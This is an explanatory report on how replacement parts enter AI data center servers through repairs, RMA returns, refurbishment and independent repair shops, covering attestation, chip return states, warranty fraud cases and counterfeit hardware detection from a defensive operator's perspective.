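# Part substitution during repair, returns and on-site service of AI servers

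## How failed parts are replaced in AI data centers

Staff at AI data centers replace broken parts every day in the servers that train and run AI models. A typical AI server holds eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic, along with ordinary processors, memory modules, drives, network cards, power supplies, fans and many cables. Most of these are field-replaceable units (FRUs), which manufacturers design so that a technician can swap them on site. Each swap installs a part that was not in the server when it left the factory. Usually this is the authorized replacement, the particular unit that the vendor or operator meant to install. Sometimes it is a different unit, called a substituted part. The cause can range from a technician picking up the wrong box to someone trying to get altered hardware into the building. Whether the operator can detect the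 substitution depends on how the repair is carried out, who handles the part before it is installed, and what evidence of identity the part carries.

### One repair, from alarm to restart

Google has published a detailed description of its repair operation in *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a diagnosis system that had run for six months across more than 50 of the company's clusters and describes the repair loop around it.

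Suppose one GPU in an eight-GPU server stops responding. Monitoring software, which continuously reads the machine's sensors and error logs, detects the fault and takes the whole machine offline. The machine then spends many hours running a large set of workloads and stress tests. If it passes, it returns to service without being opened. If it fails, the diagnosis software uses the test results, a map of how the components connect and a list of the repairs already tried to identify the FRU or FRUs that look faulty. Wen and colleagues count over 100 FRUs in each machine, with several possible repair actions for each.

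The technician then follows a set plan for that type of part. For a suspect processor, the first step is to reseat it by taking it out and plugging it back in. If the machine fails its tests again, the technician replaces the processor, and if that doesn't help, the motherboard. The machine goes back through the test suite after each action. This continues until the machine passes or has failed so many times that expert technicians take over and diagnose it by hand. Most of the elapsed time is spent waiting, since it takes even longer for a free technician to arrive than for the tests to run.

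Many failures may clear with a single reseat, according to Wen and colleagues, though they give no count. A reseat adds no new part to the server, but auditors should still pay attention to it because someone opened the chassis and handled the part. The serial numbers before and after should match, and comparing them takes almost no effort. If they differ on a ticket that records only a reseat, either the ticket or the part is wrong.

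The quality of the diagnosis also affects how many parts are replaced. When a server reported several GPUs missing, Google's software recommended GPU repairs in only 8.5% of cases. In 76.3% it pointed to the PCIe chain, the shared connection between the GPUs and the processor. The older rule-based system had trouble with mixed symptoms, such as memory errors together with a slow PCIe link. It prescribed repairs for both, although the memory module was the actual cause, which led to needless swaps or extra rounds of repair. So some of the "failed" parts that data centers send on for testing and resale probably work.

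The final retest establishes that the machine works but not which unit is inside, so a substituted part that performs to specification would pass. The inputs that Wen and colleagues list for their software include temperatures, link speeds, error codes, the number of GPUs detected and earlier repairs, but no serial numbers or cryptographic identities (Google withheld a few inputs from the list). The repair log is also an unreliable way to identify the part, because the same paper mentions mis-recorded actions in Google's repair history.

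Better records are possible. *Aurora* (2025), an account of the supercomputer of that name at Argonne National Laboratory, describes a central database that combines a live component inventory, firmware versions, failure events and maintenance operations. It also describes automation that uses this database to manage tickets for component replacements. With such records, an investigator can at least try to trace which unit was in a slot before and after a given ticket.

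### Who handles the part, and under what contract

The technician who replaces a failed part may work for any of several companies. An operator that owns its building usually employs its own technicians. One that rents space in a colocation facility, a data center shared by many customers, often relies on the facility's staff for physical work. Server vendors send field engineers for jobs that a warranty or service contract reserves to them. The vendor's depots store spares and take in failed parts, and couriers carry parts between the depots and the data center.

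Several organizations can share responsibility for a single cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster where five organizations, including a telecom company, a storage supplier and NVIDIA's Korean arm, shared one monitoring system. Vendors are often closely involved from the start. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training a family of language models, lists poorly seated cables among the problems found during initial testing and says the hardware vendors were indispensable in fixing them.

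Operators turn to vendors again when a fault is permanent. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) separates transient hardware errors, such as a network link that drops and recovers, from degraded hardware that a vendor must repair or replace. For a permanent fault, the operator opens a return merchandise authorization (RMA) and reports the failed unit's serial number. The vendor checks the warranty and issues a return number, under which the failed part is returned.

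Contracts differ mainly in the order of events. Under return-and-repair, the operator sends back the failed part first and waits for a working one. Under advance replacement, the vendor ships the new part first, and the operator then has a fixed number of days to return the failed part or pay for the new one. Under an on-site service contract, a field engineer brings the part, fits it and often takes the old one away. Large operators also keep a spares pool, a stock of parts on or near the premises that belongs to them or to the vendor. A technician can take a part from the pool immediately, and the replacement obtained through the RMA later restocks it.

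Spare servers, instead of spare parts, meet some of the urgent need for replacements. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) models a training job that needs 4,096 servers and starts with 16 extra, so that a standby can take over when one fails. The failed server then goes to automated repair, which takes 30 minutes in the paper's illustration, and, if that doesn't work, to manual repair, which takes three days. The model also includes repairs that only appear to succeed, after which the server returns to service with its fault and soon needs repair again.

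These arrangements affect how easily the wrong part can be installed. With advance replacement, a good unit and a dead unit of the same model are on site at the same time, often in near-identical packaging, and a technician can mistakenly fit the dead one or ship back the new one. With a spares pool, the broken server gets a unit from the shelf, and the unit the vendor sends under the RMA restocks the shelf and may go into a different server weeks later. The vendor's paperwork then lists the serial number of a part that was never installed in the repaired server, so only the operator's own stock record or work order can define the authorized replacement. If neither specifies a serial number, the operator has nothing to check the fitted part against.

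### How many parts a year

Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that at the scale of 10,000 GPUs, even a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Wen and colleagues cite one failure every 15 to 18 minutes, which works out to 80 to 96 a day. If a quarter of those failures require a new part, the cluster needs 20 to 24 replacement parts a day, or about 8,000 a year.

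Both inputs are somewhat uncertain. The interval between failures comes from two papers by engineers at Meta. Kokolis and colleagues projected about 15 minutes from the failure rate of a research cluster with 16,000 older GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 minutes. Both teams counted failures that interrupt jobs, not broken parts. Their papers also contain much lower rates. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would be 29 a day for 100,000 GPUs at eight GPUs per server. The second research cluster that Kokolis and colleagues studied had almost the same rate. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 GPUs, a rate between these lower and higher figures, but 17 failures are too few to scale up two-hundredfold with much confidence.

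| Basis | Failures a day at 100,000 GPUs | New parts a year, if one failure in four needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Kokolis and colleagues, one failure every 15 minutes | 96 | 8,800 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, one failure every 18 minutes | 80 | 7,300 |
| Lablup, 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 61 | 5,600 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 29 | 2,600 |

The one-in-four share is harder to establish, because operators rarely publish how many parts they fit. Kokolis and colleagues give only a ratio for GPU swaps, which were about three times as frequent in one research cluster as in the other. Warranty accounts don't provide the share either. Warranty Week (2026) puts AMD's claims at 0.69% of product sales in 2025, up from 0.43% the year before, but this figure measures the value of claims across the whole company.

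Some evidence supports a higher share. Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions to hardware-related failures, and 22.9% to GPU memory alone. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 41% of the maintenance tickets in a ByteDance cluster as hardware faults, 13% as facility faults and 46% as software.

But a hardware fault often clears without new hardware. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures carried a GPU error code, and for all ten NVIDIA recommends first restarting the application, the GPU or the server. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. It describes one incident in which a small control processor on a GPU hung, keeping a server out of use for 23 hours and ending with a reboot. The paper also explains that when a row of a GPU's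 memory goes bad, the GPU maps in a spare row. Once a memory bank has no spares left, the remapping fails, and staff replace GPUs that report this failure repeatedly.

In clusters that serve models to users, the share may be lower still. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) covers 18 weeks on a cluster with 783 NVIDIA B200 GPUs and 135 others, where most failures left the GPUs and their contents intact. As a rough cross-check, *ReviveMoE* (2026) quotes an IBM figure of 2 to 5% hardware failures a month, many of which needed vendor repair. If that means 2 to 5% of servers, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 hardware failures a year, not all of which would require a replacement part.

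So 8,000 looks like the upper end for failures that interrupt work, and a figure nearer 3,000 is just as defensible. The number of parts replaced could be higher, because a dead fan or redundant power supply may not interrupt any job and so escape these counts, and one stubborn fault can use up several parts before the machine passes. This uncertainty is tolerable for someone designing an inspection process, because whether staff handle seven parts a day or 24, they can record every serial number but cannot send every part to a laboratory.

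Replacement parts will not be spread evenly across the servers. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of those exclusions were precautionary, so they don't translate directly into repairs. Still, a few troublesome servers are probably opened repeatedly, and their parts will differ most from the factory parts list.

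### Serial numbers, keys and attestation

The most familiar way to identify a part is by its serial number. The maker prints it on a label and usually also stores it in the part's electronics, where management software can read it. Serial numbers work well for bookkeeping but are weak proof of a part's identity, because a label is easy to print and a stored number can often be rewritten.

A device identity key is much harder to copy. It is a private key, a long secret number unique to one chip, and the chip is designed never to release it. The maker issues a certificate, a small signed file that ties the matching public key to that chip. To check a GPU, a remote computer sends it a random number. The GPU signs the number with its private key, and the computer verifies the signature using the public key in the certificate. Replaying an old signature fails because the random number is new each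 time.

Attestation also checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs on the part. As the part starts up, it computes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware, then signs a report containing them and the random number. A service called the verifier receives the report, checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the fingerprints with reference values for approved firmware. It then applies the operator's policy, which might let the server rejoin the cluster or hold it back. Checks of this kind are moving into routine fleet management. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, launched in May 2026, offers integrity validation alongside health monitoring, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports.

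Many field-replaceable units (FRUs), such as ordinary cables and fans, have no chip that could hold an authentication key, and parts with such a chip authenticate themselves in different ways. Even a valid report shows only that a part is genuine and has approved firmware. To confirm that it is the right unit, the verifier also needs a record of which unit the operator meant to install.

### Four kinds of substituted part

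A counterfeit is an imitation, or a cheaper part with false markings. It may work well enough to pass the stress tests. If the real part has a device identity key, the counterfeit should fail attestation, because its seller cannot produce a key that the maker has certified. If the real part has no key, the operator has to rely on physical inspection and on knowing where the part came from.

A used part sold as new is harder to detect because the hardware is genuine. Its key and certificate are valid and its firmware may be up to date, so it can pass attestation despite its prior use. A GPU that has used up most of its spare memory rows may work perfectly on arrival but fail months early. A refurbished part is acceptable if the seller declares it and the buyer agreed to it.

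Someone may also have modified a genuine part by changing its firmware or hardware. Attestation can reveal changed firmware if the part measures that firmware, but it may miss a change to the circuit board that does not affect the measured firmware.

A replacement can also be a genuine part but the wrong unit. It may be the right model, untouched and working, but with a different serial number from the one on the work order, or it may be a closely related model that fits the same slot. Most cases are probably clerical errors. Such a part can pass every test of authenticity, and only a comparison with the operator's records reveals the mismatch. A deliberate swap can look exactly the same at the rack. Operators will be tempted to ignore mismatches when the part is genuine and the machine works, but staff who routinely do so will not notice the deliberate swaps.

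### What an attacker could want

Most people who pass off counterfeit or used parts presumably want the price of the part. Others have a stronger motive when a cluster holds the weights of an advanced AI model, the learned numbers that make up the model, because whoever copies the weights has the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for defending against state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, and it lists supply chain compromise among the routes of attack. A part inside the server could help such an attacker steal weights or cryptographic keys, corrupt training or research results unnoticed, or disable machines at a chosen moment. The draft therefore calls for AI chips with a built-in identity and attestation, and for counterfeit and tamper checks on components. It also warns that the threat models behind today's commercial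 AI chips exclude physical attacks, so an operator should put less trust in a passing attestation report when outsiders have had unsupervised access to the part.

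## Returned and refurbished parts

A failed part usually leaves the data center within a few weeks. It goes back to a vendor or repairer for testing and is then repaired, resold or scrapped, a process known in the trade as reverse logistics. Vendors send out some repaired parts as replacements, so a part that failed in one customer's server can end up in another's. An operator therefore needs to know what leaves with the old part and where the new one has been.

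### From the server to the depot

The paperwork for a return starts before the part is shipped. NVIDIA opens a numbered support case, and one of its engineers must confirm through troubleshooting that the hardware needs replacing before the company starts the return procedure (RMA). The customer then gets a notification and can track the return in an online portal. Supermicro, a large maker of GPU servers, issues an RMA number only to customers who supply the model, serial number, invoice details and reason for the return. It refuses any box without a valid RMA number on the outside, and the number expires if the product doesn't arrive within 30 days.

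Where a failed part goes depends on who made the server. NVIDIA takes back parts from its own DGX servers. According to NVIDIA's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025), the company also helps customers diagnose GPUs in other makers' servers, but those customers must arrange the replacement through the server's maker. The failed GPU may go to that maker's depot first, and the operator may never learn whether NVIDIA examined it.

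The deadline for returning the old part under advance replacement varies by vendor. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), the customer must hand it to the carrier within ten days, in packaging that NVIDIA provides, or pay the list price of the new part. Supermicro allows 30 days. HPE (Hewlett Packard Enterprise) allows up to 30 days in its exchange service for customers who do their own repairs. If a cluster replaces seven to 24 parts a day, a ten-day window could leave 70 to 240 failed parts on site at once. To prevent mix-ups, technicians should tag each failed part as they remove it and store it well away from the spares.

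HPE bears the risk of loss while the replacement travels to the customer, but the customer bears it on the way back. Customers therefore have good reason to keep the waybill number of every return, as the server maker Dell advises. Dell owns all parts removed during its warranty repairs. At Lenovo, the old part becomes the company's property and the replacement becomes the customer's (Lenovo, 2023). Once ownership passes, the customer has no say in whether the old part is scrapped or installed in someone else's server.

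| Stage | Who has the part | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Technician | Work order with server, slot and serial number |
| Waiting for pickup | Operator's stockroom | RMA number, matched to the serial number |
| Shipping | Courier | Waybill number |
| Testing and repair | Vendor's depot or its contractor | Test log and list of components replaced |
| Restocking or resale | Vendor, then the next customer | Stock entry that states the part's history |
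| Scrapping | Recycler | Certificate of destruction with the serial number |

The operator controls these records only until pickup. After that, they belong to the courier, the vendor and the vendor's contractors. A customer who wants to see a depot's test log or proof of scrapping should write that requirement into the contract.

### Paying to keep the failed part

An operator that wants to keep its failed parts can buy a retention contract, under which the vendor still sends replacements. NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2020) describes two versions for its DGX A100 server, one for drives only and one for every component that might hold sensitive data. HPE (2016) covers memory, network cards, controllers, processors and system boards. The customer must say before the replacement that it intends to keep the part, send HPE the information on the part's label, and afterwards destroy the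 part or permanently withdraw it from use. Dell's *Keep Your Hard Drive and Keep Your Component for Enterprise* (2024) offers similar cover for motherboards, memory and power supplies, with no limit on the number of failures.

The terms for keeping failed GPUs are tighter because GPUs are expensive. Dell's *Keep Your GPU* (2024) requires a separate contract for each server and allows one repair per server during the contract's term. It also limits customers to keeping 5% of the GPUs installed in their covered servers. A customer with 10,000 covered GPUs could keep 500 and would have to return any others that failed. Customers may reach the limit of one repair per server much sooner, because failures tend to concentrate in a few machines. Dell also excludes GPUs that it replaces on its own initiative. Both Dell and HPE reserve the right to cancel a customer's retention cover if replacements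 are well above normal failure rates.

If a customer has paid to keep a GPU but sends it back, even by mistake, Dell becomes the owner and has no duty to return it or erase any data on it. Dell asks customers to tell the on-site technician that they have bought the service. A note on the work order, visible before anyone opens the chassis, would be more reliable than counting on someone to remember.

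Returning a failed part is cheaper than keeping it, and it gives the vendor a chance to find out why the part failed. The operator also avoids having to guard and eventually destroy a growing stock of failed hardware. Keeping the part makes sense when it may hold secrets that nobody can erase with confidence, or when the operator doesn't want outsiders to study it. In a cluster that holds valuable model weights, drives and mainboards seem the most important parts to keep. Keeping the old part doesn't affect the replacement, however, which may be a part that another customer returned.

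### What a returned part still holds

Server makers publish lists of the memory inside each model, including what survives when the power goes off. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server, contains some reassuring entries. The main memory modules lose their contents without power. The same is true of the memory on a GPU, where the weights of a model sit while it runs. (Dell documents optional components separately, and this list does not cover the GPUs.)

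Many other parts of the server also retain data. The mainboard has a 32 MB chip for the boot firmware and an 8 GB chip for the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that staff use to manage the server remotely. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, stores encryption keys and signs measurements of the boot process. A chip in the front control panel holds the server's service tag and a copy of its event log. If the power fails, the storage controller's 8 GB of flash memory preserves data not yet written to the drives. The power supplies also contain their own firmware, which the vendor's update software can rewrite.

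Dell lists several of these memories as having no write protection, so a returned part can leak the previous customer's secrets and carry altered firmware to the next customer. Deleting customer data prevents only the leak. To remove altered firmware as well, a depot has to rewrite every firmware image from a trusted copy, including those on small controllers that are easy to overlook.

The quickest way to clear data from a drive is cryptographic erase. The drive encrypts everything it stores, so destroying the key makes the contents unreadable. The current US government guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). Its publisher, the US standards agency NIST (2025), says the new edition keeps cryptographic erase and adds advice on destroying the keys. For other techniques, it refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, the National Security Agency's specifications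 or a standard their own organization has approved.

A broken drive may not respond to an erase command. If the drive was already encrypting its data before it failed and the operator keeps the key outside the drive, staff can still destroy the key. The new NIST edition clarifies when that approach may be acceptable. If the drive never encrypted its data, the remaining option is to destroy it physically, which the operator can do only if the contract allows it to keep the drive.

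NVIDIA makes DGX customers responsible for removing software and data before they return a product, and Dell accepts no liability for confidential information on returned parts. Many organizations fail to wipe equipment properly. The security company ESET bought used business routers, and SecurityWeek reports that nine of the 18 still contained their complete configuration and only five had been properly wiped. The remaining data included passwords for virtual private networks and the keys that routers use to authenticate each other. Someone holding those keys might be able to join the previous owner's network. ESET bought its routers on the secondhand market, not from a vendor's depot, but an AI cluster's switches hold the same kinds of secrets.

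### A chip state reserved for returned units

To find out why a chip failed, engineers read its internal memories, step through its code and repeat factory tests. This requires debug access, which chip makers switch off before sale because anyone who had it could read secrets or change what the chip does. Some designs therefore include a state for returned units in which debug access works again.

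OpenTitan, an open-source project, designs chips that serve as a root of trust, the component whose key and first measurements the rest of a machine's attestation depends on. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a state for returned units, called RMA. The chip records its state in one-time programmable memory, so a change of state is irreversible. In normal service, the chip is in a production state called PROD, with debug access off. To move it to RMA, someone must supply a secret token unique to that chip, which the chip's maker controls. The hardware then erases everything the owner stored in flash memory and verifies the erasure before the chip enters RMA, where its debug and test functions are open.

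The chip also computes keys from secrets that it stores permanently, so erasing the flash would not be enough. OpenTitan includes the life-cycle state in the calculation, so in the RMA state the chip computes different keys from the same secrets and can never compute the old ones again. The maker therefore cannot use its token to open a customer's chip and then impersonate the customer or read data that the customer's keys protected.

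A chip in the RMA state can never return to production. It can only move to SCRAP, which disables everything except a port that lets a depot read the chip's state. The security risk of debug access justifies making this permanent. OpenTitan decided against even a temporary debug mode for chips in service, because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. A board whose root of trust has open debug access would expose its new owner to that risk for as long as it stayed in the server.

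The problem wouldn't be visible from the outside, because the label and serial number stay the same, and the board may work perfectly. Attestation should expose it, since the chip's new keys won't match the certificate its maker issued for the old ones. That protection fails if staff assume the mismatch is a normal side effect of repair and register the new key, which is one reason to control re-enrollment tightly.

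A working chip that is only changing owners should go through a different process. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the current owner wipes any secrets and starts the chip with a signed request to unlock ownership. The chip is then ready for a new owner, with debug access still off. This works only if the chip still starts up and the old owner signs the request, so operators should do it before shipping.

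OpenTitan also has a production state called PROD_END, from which a chip can never enter the RMA state. A buyer who chooses PROD_END gives up the deepest failure analysis but can be certain that nobody can reopen the chip through the RMA state. That looks like a good trade for an operator worried about government attackers, since a root-of-trust chip costs little compared with the server around it.

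A GPU is far more complicated, and its maker may handle returns differently. Operators can ask the vendor whether its returned-unit state is permanent and whether the depot ever restocks a board after one of its chips has entered that state.

### What the vendor sends back

Supermicro may charge the customer if it finds nothing wrong with a returned part. Parts that the depot can repair go back into stock, and refurbished stock is a normal source of warranty replacements. None of the six vendors covered here promises to use only new parts. NVIDIA's DGX terms let the company use new or refurbished parts at its sole discretion, and Dell also uses both. Lenovo warns that a replacement may not be new, though it will be in good working order. HPE's exchange service supplies parts that are new or "equivalent to new in performance". Supermicro's terms mention refurbished parts only for cases where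 it lacks the stock to replace a product within 30 days, and ASUS has almost the same rule for its servers.

Dell calls any part that has been returned to the company "refurbished", including some that no customer ever used. The word could also describe a GPU that ran at full load for two years. Dell says it inspects and tests all refurbished parts, but a heavily worn part may still pass.

HPE also sells remanufactured equipment under the name Renew. According to HPE, most of it comes from demonstration stock and the rest from factory surplus and customer returns. HPE's published checklist for the process includes memory tests that run for up to 24 hours and electrical safety tests. Staff archive the test logs, pack the product in new HPE boxes and reset the warranty period in the company's database. The process is thorough and probably catches many faults, but a buyer cannot tell from the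 box or the warranty date that the product is remanufactured. The archived log does show this, so buyers have reason to ask for it by serial number.

Insisting on new parts means fewer people have handled them and avoids hidden wear, but new parts cost more and may not exist for older models. A sensible compromise is to require new GPUs, mainboards and network cards, where altered firmware could do the most damage, and to accept refurbished fans and cables. Standard warranty terms let the vendor choose between new and refurbished parts, so the operator has to negotiate this separately or buy its own new spares in advance. NVIDIA's *Value Add Support Services* includes an option for DGX customers to buy spares and manage them on site.

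Operators can also choose between an exchange and the return of their own unit. An exchange is fast, but the replacement comes from the vendor's common pool and has an unfamiliar history. HPE sends parts at whatever revision level it has in stock, so a legitimate replacement may have a different revision number and newer firmware than the original. Anyone comparing it with the old record will see these differences and must decide whether they are benign.

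Under repair-and-return, the operator gets back the same unit it sent, with the same serial number. Supermicro describes a service in which it repairs a server and returns it in the packaging it came in. The wait is longer, but the operator already knows most of the unit's history. Staff can still be misled by the familiar serial number, because the depot may have replaced components on the board and other people have had the unit for weeks. Supermicro returns a motherboard "as is" if it cannot repair it, so what looks like a completed repair can be a dead board. Staff should inspect a returning unit as carefully as a new delivery.

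### Fraudulent returns

Criminals have exploited warranty returns for years, and US courts have convicted several of them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison for Defrauding Cisco Systems* (2011) describes a scheme against Cisco, the network equipment maker. Iheanyi Frank Chinasa manufactured counterfeit equipment. He or his partner, Robert Chambliss, then told Cisco that a product under warranty was faulty. When Cisco issued a replacement and asked for the faulty unit back, the two men sent a counterfeit. The court sentenced Chinasa to seven years in prison and Chambliss to just over one, and ordered them to repay $18,761,825.

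For a scheme of that size to work, Cisco's returns department must have accepted fakes as its own products, at least for a while. If a depot repaired one and put it back into stock, another customer would receive a counterfeit from an authorized source, with correct paperwork. The Justice Department doesn't report that this happened, but the case is still a reason to ask how a vendor authenticates returned parts before refurbishing them, and whether it checks device identity keys or only labels.

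A later fraud involved no returned hardware. The IRS's *Texas man sentenced for defrauding Cisco Systems and other companies* (2022) covers Vaughn Simon, who obtained genuine serial numbers for products he didn't own. Using false names, he reported the products as broken and asked for advance replacements. He knew how to describe faults that troubleshooting could not fix. Between November 2014 and June 2017, he and two others made 284 false claims to Cisco, of which 209 succeeded and brought them more than $1.7 million of hardware. Simon was sentenced to 15 months and had to repay more than $1.9 million to Cisco and other companies.

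The fraud worked because Cisco treated knowledge of a serial number as evidence of owning the product. If someone claims a replacement using the serial number of another owner's switch, the vendor's database may list that switch as replaced while it is still running in the owner's rack. Operators should keep serial numbers out of public photographs and support forums, and should not assume that the vendor's record is right when it conflicts with their own.

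### Independent repair

Some operators use repairers with no connection to the vendor, usually because the warranty has expired. In China, operators also use them for NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs. The United States banned the sale of these GPUs to China in 2022, and NVIDIA cannot legally repair or replace those that arrived despite the ban. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a Reuters report from July 2025, describes this repair trade.

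About a dozen small companies offered such repairs, according to two of them, both in Shenzhen. One had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. It was repairing up to 500 a month, for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan each ($1,400 to $2,800), and had a test room that simulated its customers' data centers, with space for 256 servers. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month, at about 10% of the GPU's original price. These figures come from the companies, whose owners spoke anonymously. At these maximum rates, the two would repair 8,400 GPUs a year, slightly more than the upper estimate of 8,000 replacement parts of all kinds for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

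Besides swapping FRUs, the companies test software, repair fans, diagnose and fix faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replace broken components. Their number of paying customers suggests that using restricted products without approved support makes technical or economic sense, although NVIDIA told Reuters that it does not. Repairing AI accelerators component by component has become an ordinary trade. A GPU repaired this way may look and perform like any other of its model. If it still has its original GPU chip, it could pass attestation even with other components on the board replaced.

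Neither the Cisco prosecutions nor the Reuters report includes a proven case of espionage through a refurbished AI part. The men in the Cisco cases wanted hardware to sell, and the Shenzhen companies wanted repair fees. Implants are a concern because many people handle a returned part out of its owner's sight, and some of them have the tools to rework it. This justifies checking refurbished parts in a cluster that a state might target, but an operator should expect to encounter fraud, wear and honest mistakes first.

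Parts under warranty should go to the vendor for repair. Supermicro voids its warranty if anyone else has done repair work, and NVIDIA's DGX terms exclude defects caused by outside servicing. A vendor's depot also has the original firmware and the factory's test equipment. Once the warranty has run out, repair at an independent shop may cost much less than a new GPU, and the shop can return the same unit. The operator should ask the shop for a list of every component it replaced, with photographs of the board before and after. The operator, not the shop, should then reinstall the firmware from the vendor's copy.

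## Receiving and inspecting spare parts

Receiving staff must decide whether to put each replacement part into stock, whether it comes from a vendor's depot, a dealer or an independent repair shop. In known cases of counterfeit parts and used parts sold as new, buyers usually discovered the problem late, when a part malfunctioned or two records about it disagreed. With a good receiving procedure, staff find the malfunction or disagreement on a test bench, before the part goes into a server.

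### Counterfeit Cisco switches

In autumn 2019, an IT company upgraded the software on its Cisco network switches, and some of them stopped working. While arranging replacements with the vendor, the company learned that it had bought counterfeits. It asked the security company F-Secure to investigate. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes what F-Secure's hardware team found when it compared two of the counterfeits with a genuine switch.

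The differences on the outside were tiny. The port numbers were bright white instead of grey, and a button had a slightly different shape. Inside, both counterfeits lacked the genuine board's holographic sticker. One had soldering residue around a memory chip, a sign that someone had replaced the chip. It also had an extra component on the underside of a circuit board. ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered* points out that very few owners take a switch apart to look there. The other counterfeit had no add-on to find, because its makers had built the modification into the board's design.

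Checking the stored software would not have exposed the counterfeit that still worked. The software's cryptographic fingerprint matched Cisco's own copy because the added circuitry altered the software only after it had loaded. The upgrade exposed the other counterfeit because the new software tried to authenticate the hardware and failed. Janushkevich found no backdoor, and the only purpose of the modifications seems to have been to make the fakes run. However, the modifications also weakened the switches' defenses, so an intruder who broke into one could have kept control of it more easily.

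Onur Aksoy of Miami sold counterfeit Cisco equipment on a much larger scale, through at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong took older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, and modified them to pass as newer models. They often added components to get past Cisco's hardware authentication. Forged labels, boxes and documents made the devices look factory-sealed. The indictment, announced in the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies and Entities Charged in Scheme to Traffic* (2022), put the devices' retail value at over $1 billion. By his sentencing, prosecutors were citing hundreds of millions of dollars.

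Many of the devices failed in use, which cost some customers tens of thousands of dollars. The buyers included hospitals, schools and the US military, and a later review found the fakes in classified systems and in platforms that support fighter jets, according to *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments to Aksoy's companies between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent him seven letters telling him to stop, but agents did not arrest him until June 2022. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a seller who is still trading is honest.

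### Used drives sold as new

*Used Seagate hard disks in circulation as new goods*, an article on the German technology site heise online, describes a reader who bought two Seagate server drives from an online retailer in early January 2025. The casings were slightly damaged, but he wasn't concerned because the drives' standard self-monitoring data looked normal. A few days later he checked FARM, a more detailed log that Seagate keeps on its server drives, which recorded 10,000 and 15,000 hours of use. He ordered replacements from a different dealer, and those had run for 22,000 hours, or about two and a half years. Seagate confirmed that the standard counters can be reset and that the FARM figures were probably right.

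More than 250 readers eventually wrote in about such drives, according to heise online's *Hard disk fraud*. In an earlier count by heise, which included cases from Switzerland, the UK and the United States, the drives had run for around 25,000 hours on average. They may have come from data farms for the cryptocurrency Chia, which were closing as it became unprofitable, but heise could not establish how the drives entered the retail trade.

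The fraudsters then began to alter the running hours in the FARM log too, so that the two records agreed. heise online's *Even more sophisticated* describes what still showed that the drives were used, such as separate counters for the read and write heads. The production date also helped, since a new drive should reach its buyer within about six months of production.

Once buyers rely on one of a drive's counters, fraudsters have a reason to rewrite it. Receiving staff should therefore compare several records, including at least one held outside the part, such as the maker's warranty database. If that database shows that the maker sold a drive with the same serial number to another company three years ago, that is strong evidence of a problem, whatever the drive's own counters show.

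### Fake memory in the 2026 shortage

Demand from AI data centers has made memory scarce, and some smaller phone and laptop makers have had to test incoming chips for fakes, according to a September 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*, which cites Reuters. The incentive to forge chips is likely to last, because the chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix expects the shortage to continue until 2030.

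Some fakes are crude. A Chinese blogger paid 179 yuan (about $25) for a 16 GB module labeled as SK Hynix DDR5, the current generation of memory. The computer would not start with it, and when the blogger cut the chips open, he or she found a plate and glue but no silicon. 黑白 (2026), in *100多就能买DDR5 16GB*, adds that the computer also reported a processor error on the second attempt, so the fake may have been able to damage other hardware. Blake (2026), in *‘Someone swapped the sticks for light enhancement kits’*, describes an Amazon customer who ordered Corsair memory and received dummy modules that only light up.

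Other counterfeits take more effort to spot. A buyer who removed the metal heat spreader from a Kingston DDR5 module found DDR4 chips with false markings underneath. The heat spreader had also hidden soldering residue and unused contacts, according to Hardware Compass' *DDR4-es chipekkel hamisítottak DDR5-ös memóriát* (2026). Another buyer paid 100,000 rupees (about $1,100) for an 8 TB Samsung solid-state drive, but his computer showed only about 128 GB. The Greater Manchester Cyber Foundry warns that a low price may be the only reason to suspect a cloned device, but the price of this drive was not unusually low, according to 快科技's *芯片级造假！花8000元买三星8TB旗舰SSD* (2026).

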